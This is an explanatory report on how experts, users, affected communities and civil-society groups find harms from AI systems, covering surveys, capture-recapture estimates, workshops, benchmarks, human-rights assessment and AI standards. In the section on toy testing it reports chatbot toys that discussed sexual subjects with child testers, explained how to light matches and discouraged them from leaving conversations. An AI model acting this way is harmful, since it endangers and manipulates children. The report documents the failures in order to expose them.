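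The Reddit posts suggest that users can report these hidden problems once something reveals them. Thousands wrote about AI being trained on their data, often after finding a setting or reading about a deal between companies. The absence of environmental harm from the Reddit taxonomy partly reflects what people choose to post about, since 11.6% of the survey's participants mentioned it when asked about AI's overall impact.

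People also named a wider range of harms when given a specific scenario than when asked a general question. Asked about AI's impact, they mostly mentioned jobs, the environment and the loss of creativity or critical thinking. Given a scenario, they also mentioned injuries, financial losses and legal trouble. The same type of failure suggested different harms in different settings. For example, a mistake about African countries could spoil a trivia night, while a mistake about nuts could kill an allergic guest. The researchers added categories for answers that did not fit their existing list of harms, such as punishment at school or work for using AI without permission.

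### Why different ratings do not add risks

In most comparisons of experts and the public, both groups rate a fixed list of items. For *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 119 academics who work on AI and 1,100 members of the German public (the abstract gives 1,110). Each person rated 15 of 71 short predictions for the next ten years, such as "AI creates many jobs". The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100.

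| Average rating | Academics | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | +25 | +13 |
| Risk | +19 | +35 |
| Benefit | +15 | −5 |
| Overall value | −4 | −20 |

The academics saw less risk and more benefit, but the differences were generally small compared with the variation within each group. The two groups also ordered the predictions similarly, and their average ratings correlated at 0.73 for likelihood and 0.86 for overall value, where 1 is a perfect correlation. One of the larger disagreements was over whether AI would lead to personal loneliness, which the public rated at +26 for likelihood and the academics at −22.

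An earlier American survey found a similar pattern for risk. In October 2023, *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 118 researchers from leading machine-learning conferences and 396 registered voters about 18 risks, from biased decisions to human extinction. Voters rated the risks as more likely and more damaging than the researchers did, though the two groups broadly agreed on how the risks compared with each other. In the survey by Brauner and colleagues, however, the academics rated the predictions as more likely than the public did, probably because its list included hopeful predictions, such as better health, while the American one contained only dangers.

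In both surveys, the researchers decided what to ask about before any member of the public took part. Brauner and colleagues developed their predictions from expert workshops and earlier research. The American questionnaire had sliders for 18 risks and no way for respondents to add others. Voters were more worried than experts about terrorists using AI, which might raise the ranking of that risk but did not add a new one to the list. Gruetzemacher and colleagues could not tell whether the voters were too alarmed or the experts too complacent.

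If nurses rate overreliance on AI at 5 out of 5 and AI researchers rate it at 3, the hospital learns that its nurses are worried, but it still has no record of the blood pressure field. A gap in ratings can show where to ask more questions. If someone asked the German participants why they expected loneliness, their answers might include a harm that the academics had not considered.

### Estimating what two lists both miss

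Comparing two lists shows which items are missing from one of them, but not which are missing from both. Ecologists face a similar problem when they count animals they cannot see. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains their method, called capture-recapture, in which they catch some animals, tag and release them, and later catch a second group. The smaller the share of the second group that has tags, the larger the population probably is.

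Software engineers use the same reasoning to decide whether to keep looking for defects. The more overlap there is between the defects that different inspectors find, the fewer probably remain undiscovered. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) applies the method to bug reports from large groups of outside testers. In its example, six batches of reports contain 12 different bugs, seven of which appear only once, and the formula predicts 24 bugs in total.

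Here is how it could work for AI risks, with invented numbers. Experts list 40 harms and users list 30, and 12 harms appear on both lists. The experts therefore found 12 of the users' 30 harms, or 40%. If they also found 40% of all harms, their 40 harms are 40% of the total:

40 × 30 / 12 = 100

The two lists contain 58 different harms (40 + 30 − 12), so the estimate is that both missed 42.

*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026) sets out the assumptions behind this formula. The population must stay the same between the two counts, every member must have the same chance of being caught, being caught once must not affect the chance of being caught again, and nobody may mistake one individual for another. Lists of AI risks can violate all four. New products create new harms between one list and the next, which violates the first assumption,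 but violations of the other three cause larger problems.

| What changes in the example | Experts' list | Users' list | Shared | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 30 | 12 | 100 |
| Both groups read the same news | 40 | 30 | 20 | 60 |
| The groups look in different places | 40 | 30 | 6 | 200 |
| Different names hide three matches | 40 | 30 | 9 | 133 |
| Users split a shared harm into four, and all four count as matches | 40 | 33 | 15 | 88 |
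| Users split a shared harm into four, and one counts as a match | 40 | 33 | 12 | 110 |

In the second and third rows, the lists are not independent. The estimate is too low if experts and users learn about harms from the same articles, because their lists then overlap more than independent lists would. It is too high if experts concentrate on harms to society and users on harms they see on their own screens, because the lists then overlap less. Both effects can occur at once, and two lists are not enough to determine which is stronger.

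The last three rows show the effect of names and categories. One list may say "overreliance" where the other says "AI addiction", and a compiler who misses the match raises the estimate. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) explains the same problem in ecology, where errors in reading genetic samples create "ghost" animals that nobody catches again, so the population looks larger than it is. The breadth of categories also affects the estimate, because one broad privacy category can match one, two or all four of the narrower ones.

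The estimated number of kinds of harm depends heavily on what counts as a match between the Reddit taxonomy's 47 subcategories and the MIT repository's 24. Counting only the 13 full matches gives an estimate of about 87, and including the eight partial matches gives about 54, so neither figure means much.

More lists would help somewhat. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) gives four inspectors as the minimum for a useful estimate in software inspection. With several lists, statisticians can also allow for some kinds of dependence between them. But *Estimating the Number of Fatal Victims of the Peruvian Internal Armed Conflict* (2019), which uses the method to estimate how many deaths no list recorded, warns that the result depends on how well the model describes unrecorded cases when it has been fitted only to recorded ones.

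That is a particular problem for harms that nobody can see. Suppose there are 200 harms, and neither experts nor users have any chance of noticing 100 of them. Experts could list 40 of the others and users 30, with 12 in common, and the formula would still estimate a total of 100. The credit model's refusals by postcode could easily be among the harms it leaves out.

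## Affected communities: people exposed to AI systems they did not choose

People who are denied credit because of a model's output are an affected community. Most of them don't know the model exists, and they have no account with the company that built it. An applicant who suspects something went wrong can write only to the lender, which may have bought the model from another company and know little about how it works. Incident databases lack first-hand reports from children, who often depend on an adult even to complain.

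Some harms also fall on a group in such a way that no one can tell which members suffered them. If a lender's model refuses 12% of applicants in one postcode and 6% of equally reliable applicants in the next, about half of the refusals in the first postcode are due to the model, but no applicant can tell whether hers is one of them. In other cases, such as Māori data sovereignty, the objection belongs to the community as a whole.

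Organisers who want to hear from affected people about an AI system's harms must first find them, tell them about the system and bring them together. Each step gives the organisers some influence over what the participants will say.

### A community audit in 90 minutes

In a community audit, members of an affected group examine AI systems for harms to people like themselves. *Queering the Audits* (Pranav, Valentine et al., 2026) describes one in which 16 queer people examined four kinds of system. To justify this approach, the paper cites *Power to the People?* (Birhane et al., 2022) for the argument that standard audits rely on averages and miss harms that only people with experience of them can see. For example, a filter that judges 99% of photographs correctly could still wrongly remove every photograph of a drag performer if those make up no more than 1% of the total.

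The organisers came from Queer in AI, a network of queer researchers, and recruited participants at their own workshop during EurIPS 2025, an AI conference. They also wrote the four scenarios:

- a mental health chatbot for queer youth
- a free chatbot that sells advertising based on what users confide
- a filter that removes sexually explicit images from social media
- the work of people who label hateful content to train such filters

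Each scenario went to a group of four people with relevant expertise. The groups had 30 minutes to fill in a worksheet, on which they sorted harms into content, conduct, contact and contract and noted where in a system's development each harm began. Researchers had first developed these four categories for online risks to children. The groups then picked their main findings and presented them to everyone.

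The findings on labelling work show what such an audit can add. A queer worker may spend all day reading hateful content aimed at queer people. If she lives in a country that criminalises homosexuality, she can't safely explain why the work distresses her, and she risks prosecution if she organises with colleagues or goes to court. A general warning about labellers' mental health might lead a company to offer counselling, but that would do little for a worker who cannot safely tell the counsellor what is wrong.

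Participants also noted that a flawed chatbot might do more good than harm for a queer person with no safe access to a therapist.

The groups chose what to present, but the researchers sorted the worksheets and identified the common themes. A harm from any other kind of system, such as software that screens tenants, had no obvious place on the worksheet. The participants all had backgrounds in AI or AI policy, so some might have qualified for an expert panel. Pranav and colleagues acknowledge that people without such backgrounds might find different harms, and that the shared worksheet may have led the groups towards similar answers.

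They also did not compare the workshop with a technical audit of the same systems, so they cannot show that it found anything an audit would miss. For most of the harms, they cite earlier research that had already documented something similar. The workshop is therefore better evidence that community members without training in auditing can quickly identify known harms than that they will find new ones.

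### Futures Wheel workshops

Audits look for harms in existing systems, while a Futures Wheel helps participants explore what might happen if a technology became common. They write the development in the middle of a large sheet and its direct consequences in a ring around it. They then add a second ring for what would follow from those consequences, and a third for what would follow from the second. For example, if a city put facial recognition in its railway stations, the first ring might include some people avoiding the station next to a drug clinic. The second might include those people missing appointments, and the third might include the clinic losing funding because attendance had fallen.

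Under the usual brainstorming rules, a participant can add a direct consequence only if everyone else finds it plausible, as Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) explain in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*. This unanimity rule keeps out irrelevant ideas, but it can also keep out a real harm that only one person in the room has experienced. For example, if a man says that shop cameras keep mistaking him for a thief and the others don't believe him, he can't add that harm.

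The Global AI Dialogues used an adapted version of the wheel. *Anticipating Risks and Identifying Governance Measures* (Ullstein, Hohendanner and Grossklags, 2025) reports that 284 people took part in Germany, Nigeria, Japan, India, Mexico and Bolivia in the second half of 2024, while *Initiating the Global AI Dialogues* (Hohendanner, Ullstein and colleagues, 2025) gives 288. Local teams advertised the events and chose participants from the registrants, partly at random, to balance gender, age and knowledge of AI. They paid all participants.

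Most sessions lasted six hours. Participants tried out AI tools, read summaries of local news and picked a question, such as what would happen if the police adopted facial processing. They mapped the consequences in groups of about four to seven. When they ran out of ideas, a facilitator handed out cards describing risks from the academic literature. Each person then had three or four votes, and the group discussed the likelihood and seriousness of any consequence that received at least one. One person could therefore keep a harm under discussion, which is much harder under the unanimity rule. Finally, the groups identified who might be harmed and what measures would help, and researchers in each country sorted the results into themes.

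Hohendanner and colleagues analysed how 76 people in Nigeria, Japan and Germany discussed generative AI. Participants in all three countries wanted AI to be accessible, but those in Nigeria worried about the price of the tools and unreliable internet connections, while those in Japan and Germany worried about people who lack digital skills. Only two of the 14 discussion groups talked about environmental harm, and none explicitly mentioned disinformation.

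The discussions of facial processing are more relevant to people who cannot opt out. According to Ullstein and colleagues, participants identified the risks of inaccurate results, misuse of data, loss of anonymity and changes in how people behave. At least three-quarters of them still thought the technology could be part of a desirable future if it met certain conditions.

Most expert lists already include these broad themes. The details that might have been new, such as which people would avoid which places, are easily lost when researchers sort hundreds of sticky notes. The participants were also members of the public who did not need to have been harmed by the technology, and Hohendanner and colleagues say their sample was rather educated.

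The discussions were not independent of the other channels either, because the organisers supplied both news stories and academic risks. All five Nigerian groups chose to discuss education, which the researchers suggest may reflect recent Nigerian media coverage.

### Simulated stakeholders

Workshop participants who start with a blank sheet tend to spend much of their time on familiar risks. Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026), in *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, tried to give them a better starting point by having AI models play the people a system might affect. Their tool works in four steps:

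1. It starts with five roles: developers, designers, decision-makers, end users and regulators. A language model takes each role and suggests other people who affect the system or are affected by it, and the tool repeats this with the new roles.
2. It links the roles into a network, so that each simulated person receives ideas from a few others and not from everyone.
3. Each simulated person lists risks after reading the lists of those linked to it.
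4. The tool ranks the risks by who raised them. It favours roles that connect otherwise separate groups, measured by how often the shortest path between two other roles runs through them.

The researchers tested the tool on companion chatbots with 40 young chatbot users, mostly from non-Western backgrounds, who worked in 11 teams. Five randomly chosen teams received a list of risks that AI practitioners had brainstormed in earlier workshops. The other six received a list of the same length from the simulation. All the teams then made a Futures Wheel.

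| Average number of risks per team | Given practitioners' risks | Given simulated risks |
|---|---|---|
| First ring | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Second ring | 5.2 | 8.7 |
| Third ring | 5.2 | 7.2 |
| Total | 15.6 | 21.1 |

Teams that started with simulated risks did not name more direct harms than the other teams, but they named more of the harms that follow from direct harms. They also listed more social, economic and environmental harms (5.6 versus 2.4 per team) and more failures of the AI system itself (3.5 versus none), but slightly fewer privacy and security harms (1.0 versus 1.5).

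This is a promising result from a very small experiment. With only five teams in the comparison group, one team listing ten more risks would have raised the group's average by two. The researchers counted risks without checking how many were new or likely. The lists may also explain some of the differences between categories, because a team that reads about system failures will probably write about them.

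The evidence that the simulation produces novel risks is weaker than it looks. Five AI experts scored risks for novelty, but the evaluation included only risks that practitioners had also named, so it cannot show whether the simulation found any that practitioners missed. Of the 244 risks practitioners named, 136 did not match any in the simulations. One of the risks with the top novelty score was a simulated parent's warning about unhealthy overreliance on a chatbot, but the MIT repository already includes overreliance.

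The experiment also did not test whether simulated people could replace real ones, since no team received a list written by people whom chatbots had harmed. There are good reasons to doubt that they could. An AI model might work out that nurses without a blood pressure reading will guess, but it cannot report that the nurses on a particular ward do so. Zhou and colleagues warn that simulated members of marginalised groups may be caricatures, and advise against submitting the tool's output to an auditor or regulator in place of real testimony. They suggest using it to decide whom to invite. If a simulated pharmacist raises a serious risk, for example, the organisers have a reason to recruit a real one.

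Members of simulated groups may also agree too much. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, cite a study in which the preferences of 21 language models varied far less than those of 15,000 people in five countries. Better models may narrow that gap, but they would not meet Fiorino's normative reason for participation, because a model cannot exercise a tenant's right to a say in how landlords judge her.

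### What a majority label hides

AI companies and researchers also consult much larger numbers of people by paying them to rate AI output. Many safety benchmarks, which are standard tests of how often a model does something harmful, need someone to decide which outputs count as harmful. If several people rate each output, the designers often keep only the majority's answer.

Suppose 100 people rate a chatbot's reply, and ten of them belong to a community that it insults. All ten call it toxic, as do five of the others, so the majority label is "not toxic" by 85 to 15. A model scored against majority labels could give a thousand such replies and still get a perfect score, even if every rater from the community objected to every reply. The ratings here determine whether the harm is recorded at all, whereas in the surveys described in the previous section, different ratings changed only the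 order of a list.

Ali and colleagues asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate replies that a model without safety filters gave to gender-related prompts. Men rated the replies as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. Raters disagreed about the same reply in 85.3% of cases, but that figure overstates the conflict because even a 4 and a 5 on a five-point scale counted as a disagreement.

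The researchers then trained several models on the ratings. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity by about 53% more than training on the majority's answer, possibly because a majority vote discards the warnings of the few people who noticed a problem.

In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) use these findings to argue that a single label can hide whose values define harm. Two of the five researchers also worked on the rating study, so the two papers are not independent evidence. The team reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 81% tested only for known risks that the designers had defined in advance. They recommend asking affected communities whether a benchmark's scenarios match harms they have experienced, and they class this among the most demanding items on their checklist. When they applied the checklist to AIR 2024,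 a benchmark based on government regulations and company policies, they found no sign that its designers had asked affected communities.

Separate labels for each group would solve only part of the problem. Ali and colleagues found low agreement on toxicity within the groups they compared, between 0.33 and 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One woman's rating is therefore a poor guide to how other women would rate the same reply. Including more groups also doesn't always make a model look more harmful, since Black participants judged the replies more favourably on emotional awareness than White participants did.

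### Why companies involve people

Most of these projects are academic, so they reveal little about what companies do. For *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) surveyed 130 people who work on AI and interviewed ten of them. Each described one system they had worked on and chose from a list of reasons for involving stakeholders.

| Reason for involving stakeholders | Share of practitioners |
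|---|---|
| To understand their needs | 58% |
| To understand their concerns | 52% |
| To make the system easier to use | 48% |
| To fit customers' expectations | 41% |
| To meet legal requirements | 28% |
| To increase public trust | 14% |
| To give agency to people the system affects | 11% |

Official guidance has different priorities. The researchers also read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, such as the OECD and Amnesty International. Twenty-six of the organisations recommended involving stakeholders to redistribute power over decisions, and 22 recommended it to anticipate risks better.

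Companies that ask people about their concerns, even for commercial reasons, can discover risks, but only risks to the people they ask. Among the practitioners, 58% said they had involved typical end users. 32% said their system affected people who did not use it, but only 11% had involved any such people. 28% said their system affected the general public, but only 4% had involved members of the public. Practitioners were no more likely to involve a group if they expected the system to affect it.

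Even when a company learns of a risk, it may not act on it. One interviewee who had identified significant risks to a vulnerable group said that management would act only "when it's bad press and it's gonna affect our numbers".

The percentages describe practitioners, not companies, and most of the sample came from a paid survey platform. The participants were mainly men in the UK. The invitation mentioned stakeholder involvement, which probably attracted people already interested in it, so practice elsewhere may be worse. Those who chose legal requirements as a reason ranked these second in importance on average, which suggests that a legal duty to consult could change what companies do.

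### Decoration, burden and representation

*Participation is not a design fix for machine learning*, the title of a 2022 paper by Sloane and colleagues, sums up the common criticism that consultation can be only for show. Pranav and colleagues cite the paper to support their point that developers usually consult affected communities only after deployment. The industry survey partly supports this. The most common methods were prototype and usability testing, which tend to come after the company has decided what the system is for. None of the ten interviewees had worked out a system's purpose with its users or the people it would affect.

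Developers could consult affected communities earlier and record the result. Late consultation can still identify more harms, but by then the company may have little interest in hearing that it should not have built the system. Kallina and colleagues propose that developers complete an impact assessment at the very start, explaining how they agreed on the system's purpose with affected communities. Communities could also run more of the process themselves. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (2025), a review of research on imagined futures, describes a project in which two indigenous communities in Namibia and Angola developed their own ideas about future technology, with some help from researchers.

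Taking part also takes time, and the people with the most to report may have little to spare. The organisers of the Global AI Dialogues paid participants, and local teams helped set the amounts so that they would be fair across countries. But Hohendanner and colleagues list the budget for pay, food and venues as a limitation of the method, and pay doesn't remove the strain of describing a painful experience to strangers. Simulated stakeholders might reduce the burden if they save participants from spending an afternoon on risks everyone already knows.

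Deciding who can speak for a community is harder. *The Hall of AI* (2025) compares the views of 330 people representative of the US population with those of 100 AI influencers chosen by *Time* magazine. Influencers who were women or people of colour often held different views from women and people of colour among the public. Adding a prominent member of an under-represented group to an expert panel may therefore do little to represent the group's opinions, though that person might still know of harms the rest of the panel has missed.

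Choosing participants at random avoids relying on prominent people, but it works only if members of the community can safely put their names forward, which queer people often cannot do in countries that would prosecute them. Organisers there may have to rely on a trusted group to find participants, and should say who that group is unlikely to reach.

### How many people are enough?

A group of 16 people at a conference can identify harms from AI models with hundreds of millions of users, though it can't show how common those harms are. Only one participant has to know about a harm and mention it for it to be listed.

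Suppose a share *p* of a population has experienced a particular harm, and organisers choose *n* people from it at random. The chance that at least one of them has experienced the harm is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to the number of participants in the community audit, the three-country study and the six-country project, and to a much larger exercise with 6,000 people.

| Share who have experienced the harm | 16 people | 76 people | 284 people | 6,000 people |
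|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 56% | 98% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 53% | 94% | over 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 7% | 25% | over 99% |

Choosing the right people for a workshop can matter more than inviting a large number. A filter might, for example, wrongly remove pictures posted by 1 in 1,000 members of the public but 1 in 20 drag performers. A workshop with 16 drag performers would then have a 56% chance of including someone affected, compared with 25% for one with 284 members of the public. These figures are optimistic, because real participants are not a random sample and may not mention what they know.

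Larger exercises already exist. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit organisation, has consulted more than 6,000 people in 70 countries over seven rounds, according to its *2025 Global Dialogues Index*. Each round covers a different set of topics, and CIP uses an AI system to explore the reasons behind people's answers. Its research director, Zarinah Agnew, writes that CIP also evaluates AI models against the results. But CIP chooses the topics, so a harm that fits none of them could go unmentioned however many people take part. Participants in a small workshop could identify such a harm, and a large survey could then measure how many people it affects.

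The results also have to reach the people who write official lists. Connected by Data's *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) proposes a "Citizens' Track" in the United Nations' talks on AI, which would present delegates with the findings of existing public dialogues. It would also ask the UN's scientific panel to fill gaps in the evidence on public attitudes.

None of this helps when nobody in the community knows about the harm, as with the credit model's refusals by postcode. In the formula, *p* is then zero, so the organisers have no chance of hearing about the harm, whether they invite 16 people or 6,000. The applicants could explain how the refusals had affected them only after someone else had found the pattern and told them about it.

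## Digital-rights, human-rights and consumer organisations

An organisation that collects evidence from many loan applicants might find a pattern in the credit model's refusals that no applicant could see alone. Suppose 350 applicants from each of two postcodes, all with similar finances, sent their lender's replies to a consumer association, which they could do without knowing that a model existed. If the true refusal rates were 12% and 6%, as in the earlier example, the association would have about an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

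Three kinds of civil society organisation look for harms on other people's behalf, and each would approach the hospital's triage software differently. A digital-rights organisation would ask what happens to patients' data, including whether the manufacturer keeps it and who else can see it. If the law allowed too much, it would lobby to change the law. A human-rights organisation would ask whether the software treats some patients worse than others and whether a patient can challenge a score. A consumer organisation usually buys products and tests them, but triage software is not sold in shops, so the organisation would probably have to collect patients' complaints and look for misleading claims by the manufacturer.

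These organisations also differ over what counts as a harm. If a manufacturer secretly passed a hospital's patient records to an insurer, a digital-rights organisation would object even if the insurer never opened them. A consumer organisation might take up the case only if the hospital had promised confidentiality.

### How human-rights organisations judge severity

Many human-rights organisations judge companies by the UN's legally non-binding Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in June 2011. Under these principles, companies should judge the severity of a harm by its scale, its scope and whether anyone can put it right. *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), the UN's guide to the principles, defines scale as how grave the harm is and scope as how many people it affects. A harm is irremediable to the extent that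 nobody can return the victims to a situation at least as good as before. Money counts as a remedy only if it can do this, as it may for lost wages but not for the loss of a leg.

Conventional risk assessment combines severity with probability, often by multiplying them. The UN guide makes severity "the predominant factor" and uses probability mainly to help decide which harms to deal with first. The invented figures for the hospital below show how much this difference can matter.

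| Risk | Chance in a year | People affected | Harm points per person | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A crash makes patients wait 20 minutes longer | 90% | 10,000 | 1 | 9,000 |
| A leak reveals patients' HIV status | 5% | 200 | 50 | 500 |
| Patients die after the software misjudges a badly translated account of their symptoms | 10% | 3 | 1,000 | 300 |

Multiplication ranks the crash far above the other two risks and puts the deaths last. Under the Guiding Principles, the crash is wide in scope but minor and soon over, while nobody can reverse a death or make leaked information private again. The Council of Europe's *Relevant non-binding instruments* explains that companies that must set priorities should start with the most severe or irremediable harms, so the hospital should deal with the deaths and the leak before the crash.

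This disagreement arises partly from the number of points assigned to a death. If a death counted for 100,000 points instead of 1,000, its expected harm would be 30,000 and multiplication would also rank it first. The principles avoid the need to choose such a number, but without one they provide no way to judge whether three deaths are worse than 200 leaked diagnoses.

The two approaches differ more deeply over benefits. Suppose the software saves 30 lives a year by shortening the queue, but causes three deaths among patients who speak little of the local language. If the hospital counts only the total benefit, it records a net 27 lives saved, and the three deaths may never appear on its list of risks. Under the Guiding Principles, a company's other efforts to support human rights do not "offset" a failure to respect them. That passage is about good works elsewhere in the business, but human-rights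 organisations apply similar reasoning to the benefits of a single system. They would list the three deaths and ask why those patients bear the risk. Benefits to others can still affect what a hospital may do, because human-rights law allows proportionate limits on some rights, such as privacy.

The principles also require a company to consider risks to people as well as to itself, pay particular attention to vulnerable groups, and consult those it might affect. If it can't consult them directly, it should consider alternatives such as human-rights defenders and other members of civil society. The principles therefore treat these organisations as an imperfect substitute for affected people.

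BSR, a non-profit that advises companies, says in *A Human Rights Based Approach to Impact Assessment* that this approach can miss risks unrelated to people and does not replace technical tests. Someone checking the hospital's software for discrimination would still need accuracy figures for each group of patients.

### Welfare-fraud algorithms in Denmark

Udbetaling Danmark, the agency that pays many of Denmark's pensions and benefits, uses algorithms to choose which claimants to investigate for fraud. Amnesty International researchers studied these algorithms for more than two years, according to the Global Investigative Journalism Network's *How We Did It*. They examined documents on how the algorithms worked and spoke to people who live on benefits, then published their findings in *Coded Injustice* (2024).

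Amnesty International says UDK uses up to 60 algorithmic models. One, called Really Single, predicts whether claimants have a partner, partly from "unusual" living patterns. These could include a married couple living apart because one of them has a disability and needs adapted housing, or an immigrant family with three generations in one flat, even if they have done nothing wrong. Another model prioritises investigating people with ties to countries outside the European Economic Area.

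Amnesty's researchers looked for harms that measuring accuracy alone would miss, in addition to the flagging of innocent people. UDK collects large amounts of data about claimants and people connected with them, so a relative who never applied for anything can lose privacy. Claimants who struggle with digital services may find it hard to apply. People under investigation described living in fear, which doesn't necessarily end when an investigator clears them.

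The evidence is stronger on how the models work than on their effects. UDK gave Amnesty redacted documents but refused a joint audit with full access to the code and data. The researchers could show that a model used data on foreign ties, but not how many more immigrants than other claimants it wrongly flagged. Their main finding is therefore that the system "risks discriminating", which is enough to list discrimination as a risk but not to estimate how common it is.

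*Denmark's AI-Driven Welfare System raises concerns over privacy and discrimination* (Hoosen, 2024) reports that UDK denied the accusation. According to the GIJN article, Danish authorities also disputed specific findings, and the full report includes their replies. Amnesty argued that the system may amount to social scoring, which the EU's AI Act bans, and called on Denmark to stop using foreign ties to score people. UDK rejected the comparison with social scoring. Claimants can't switch to another provider, so bad publicity threatens a public agency less than it does a company.

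### Tests of toys with chatbots

Consumer organisations can sometimes get results much faster. For *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) at the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, examined four toys with built-in AI chatbots. They talked to the toys as a child might, asked about dangerous or adult subjects, tried to end conversations, and checked what controls parents had.

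Most of the toys had some safeguards, but these varied and sometimes failed. One toy discussed sexual subjects at length and introduced ideas that the testers had not mentioned. These additions are harder for a critic to dismiss than bad answers to the testers' own questions, which the critic could say no young child would ask. When testers said they had to go, two toys sometimes discouraged them from leaving.

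The best-known case was Kumma, a teddy bear sold by FoloToy, which had also explained how to light matches. A day after the report came out, OpenAI suspended FoloToy for breaking its rules, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. FoloToy briefly stopped selling the bear. When PIRG tested it again in December 2025, it no longer gave instructions for lighting matches or talked about sexual kinks. The company may have made the toy safer in general or blocked the topics that PIRG had publicised.

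This was one of the quickest responses to any list of AI harms, and PIRG achieved it without legal powers or inside information, helped by OpenAI's ability to cut off FoloToy's access. Parents had little chance of finding the problem. Teresa Murray, who co-wrote the report, told ConsumerAffairs (*AI toys found making disturbing comments to kids, report warns*) that people know at once when a toy breaks, but not necessarily when it contains toxic chemicals or a chatbot says something they would object to.

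An existing taxonomy would have had categories for toxic content and emotional dependence, but the tests showed how companies were creating these harms, by putting technology designed for adults into products for small children. A model's developer would not find that problem by testing the model alone. Jiao and colleagues found a similar pattern across child incidents, most of which they traced to how people designed, deployed or supervised a product.

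In January 2026, the children's media organisation Common Sense Media published *AI Toys*, its own review of the toys Grem, Bondu and Miko 3. Reviewers tried the toys with accounts set to ages from 6 to 13. The review rates their overall risk "unacceptable" and describes design features that encourage emotional attachment. This supports PIRG's concern about toys designed to keep a child talking, though adults using test accounts can't show how attached a real child would become.

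Some suspected harms take much longer to appear. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025) reports that Rachel Franz of Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, said AI toys could replace time with other people and affect children's long-term development. Testing that would mean following children for years. Fairplay nevertheless wants companies to stop selling such toys to young children, and when the toy company Mattel delayed its AI product, Franz urged it to make the delay permanent. PIRG was less categorical, noting that chatbots might give children personal help with learning, according to The National (2025).

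### Who writes Europe's AI standards

Other groups investigate the people who write the rules. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to identify and manage risks, but leaves much of the detail to technical standards. A company that follows the official European standards is presumed to comply with the law. One of those standards will cover risk management, so the people who write it can influence which harms thousands of companies look for.

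Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) of CEN and CENELEC, two private standards organisations, writes European standards for AI. Neither organisation publishes a list of the committee's members. For *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, searched LinkedIn and other websites and found 143 people who said they were on the committee or whom colleagues had named as members.

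| Members work for | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society organisations | 13 | 9% |
| Others (by subtraction) | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together made up 55% of the members. Civil society had even less representation on the national committees that feed into JTC 21, with two of the 89 places on the British committee and 4% of those on the French one.

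The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) puts the membership at more than 200, so the count missed at least 50 or so people. Corporate Europe Observatory sees no reason to suspect a bias in who listed their membership online. But consultants may advertise it to win clients, and civil servants have less reason to, so the true corporate share could be lower.

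In the same response, the Commission acknowledged that industry had a majority and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. A year later, in a February 2026 reply to an official inquiry, it instead cited a questionnaire showing that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The committee's own task group on inclusiveness had launched the questionnaire in March 2025.

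The two counts may differ mostly because they classify consultants differently. If all 24 consultants in Corporate Europe Observatory's sample called themselves independent, industry's share would fall from 55% to 38%. Corporate Europe Observatory groups them with companies because consultants don't have to disclose who pays them. Outsiders can't check whether this explains the difference, because the questionnaire's results are on a members-only platform.

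### Seats, votes and money

EU law guarantees four organisations representing small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment a role in standard-setting, but none of them can vote. National delegations can, and a company with offices in several countries can join several delegations. One anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries who voiced similar opinions turned out to have the same line manager.

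Participation also requires time and money. An expert from a non-profit said it had taken nine months just to get access to the committee's documents. The Commission replies that the EU pays the four organisations to take part. On average each year, the consumer body ANEC receives €1.37 million, the environmental body ECOS €833,000 and the trade union confederation ETUC €366,000, while Small Business Standards received €1.65 million. These sums cover every kind of standard, from toys to machinery, so they don't show how much goes towards AI.

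Some of these organisations have more influence than their number of seats suggests. Small Business Standards leads the working group responsible for the risk management standard, ANEC has experts in every working group, and ETUC leads the task group on inclusiveness. Civil society members also told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were improving the drafts. However, an official in one national committee said that about 20 people follow the work there and at most five write the standards.

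The drafters can change what counts as a risk, as a dispute over the word shows. The committee considered building on an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, which treats risk as risk to the organisation. One expert said this would have let companies weigh people's rights against profit. The Commission eventually ruled the standard unsuitable, partly because its definition of risk does not match the AI Act's. It isn't clear from either account who raised the problem first, so civil society may not deserve the credit.

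In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations and meeting minutes, make consultants name their clients, and improve the balance of interests. It proposed rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups. The Commission objected that the conflict-of-interest rules for those groups would exclude AI companies and deprive the committee of technical knowledge. It added that anyone can comment on a draft standard during a public enquiry.

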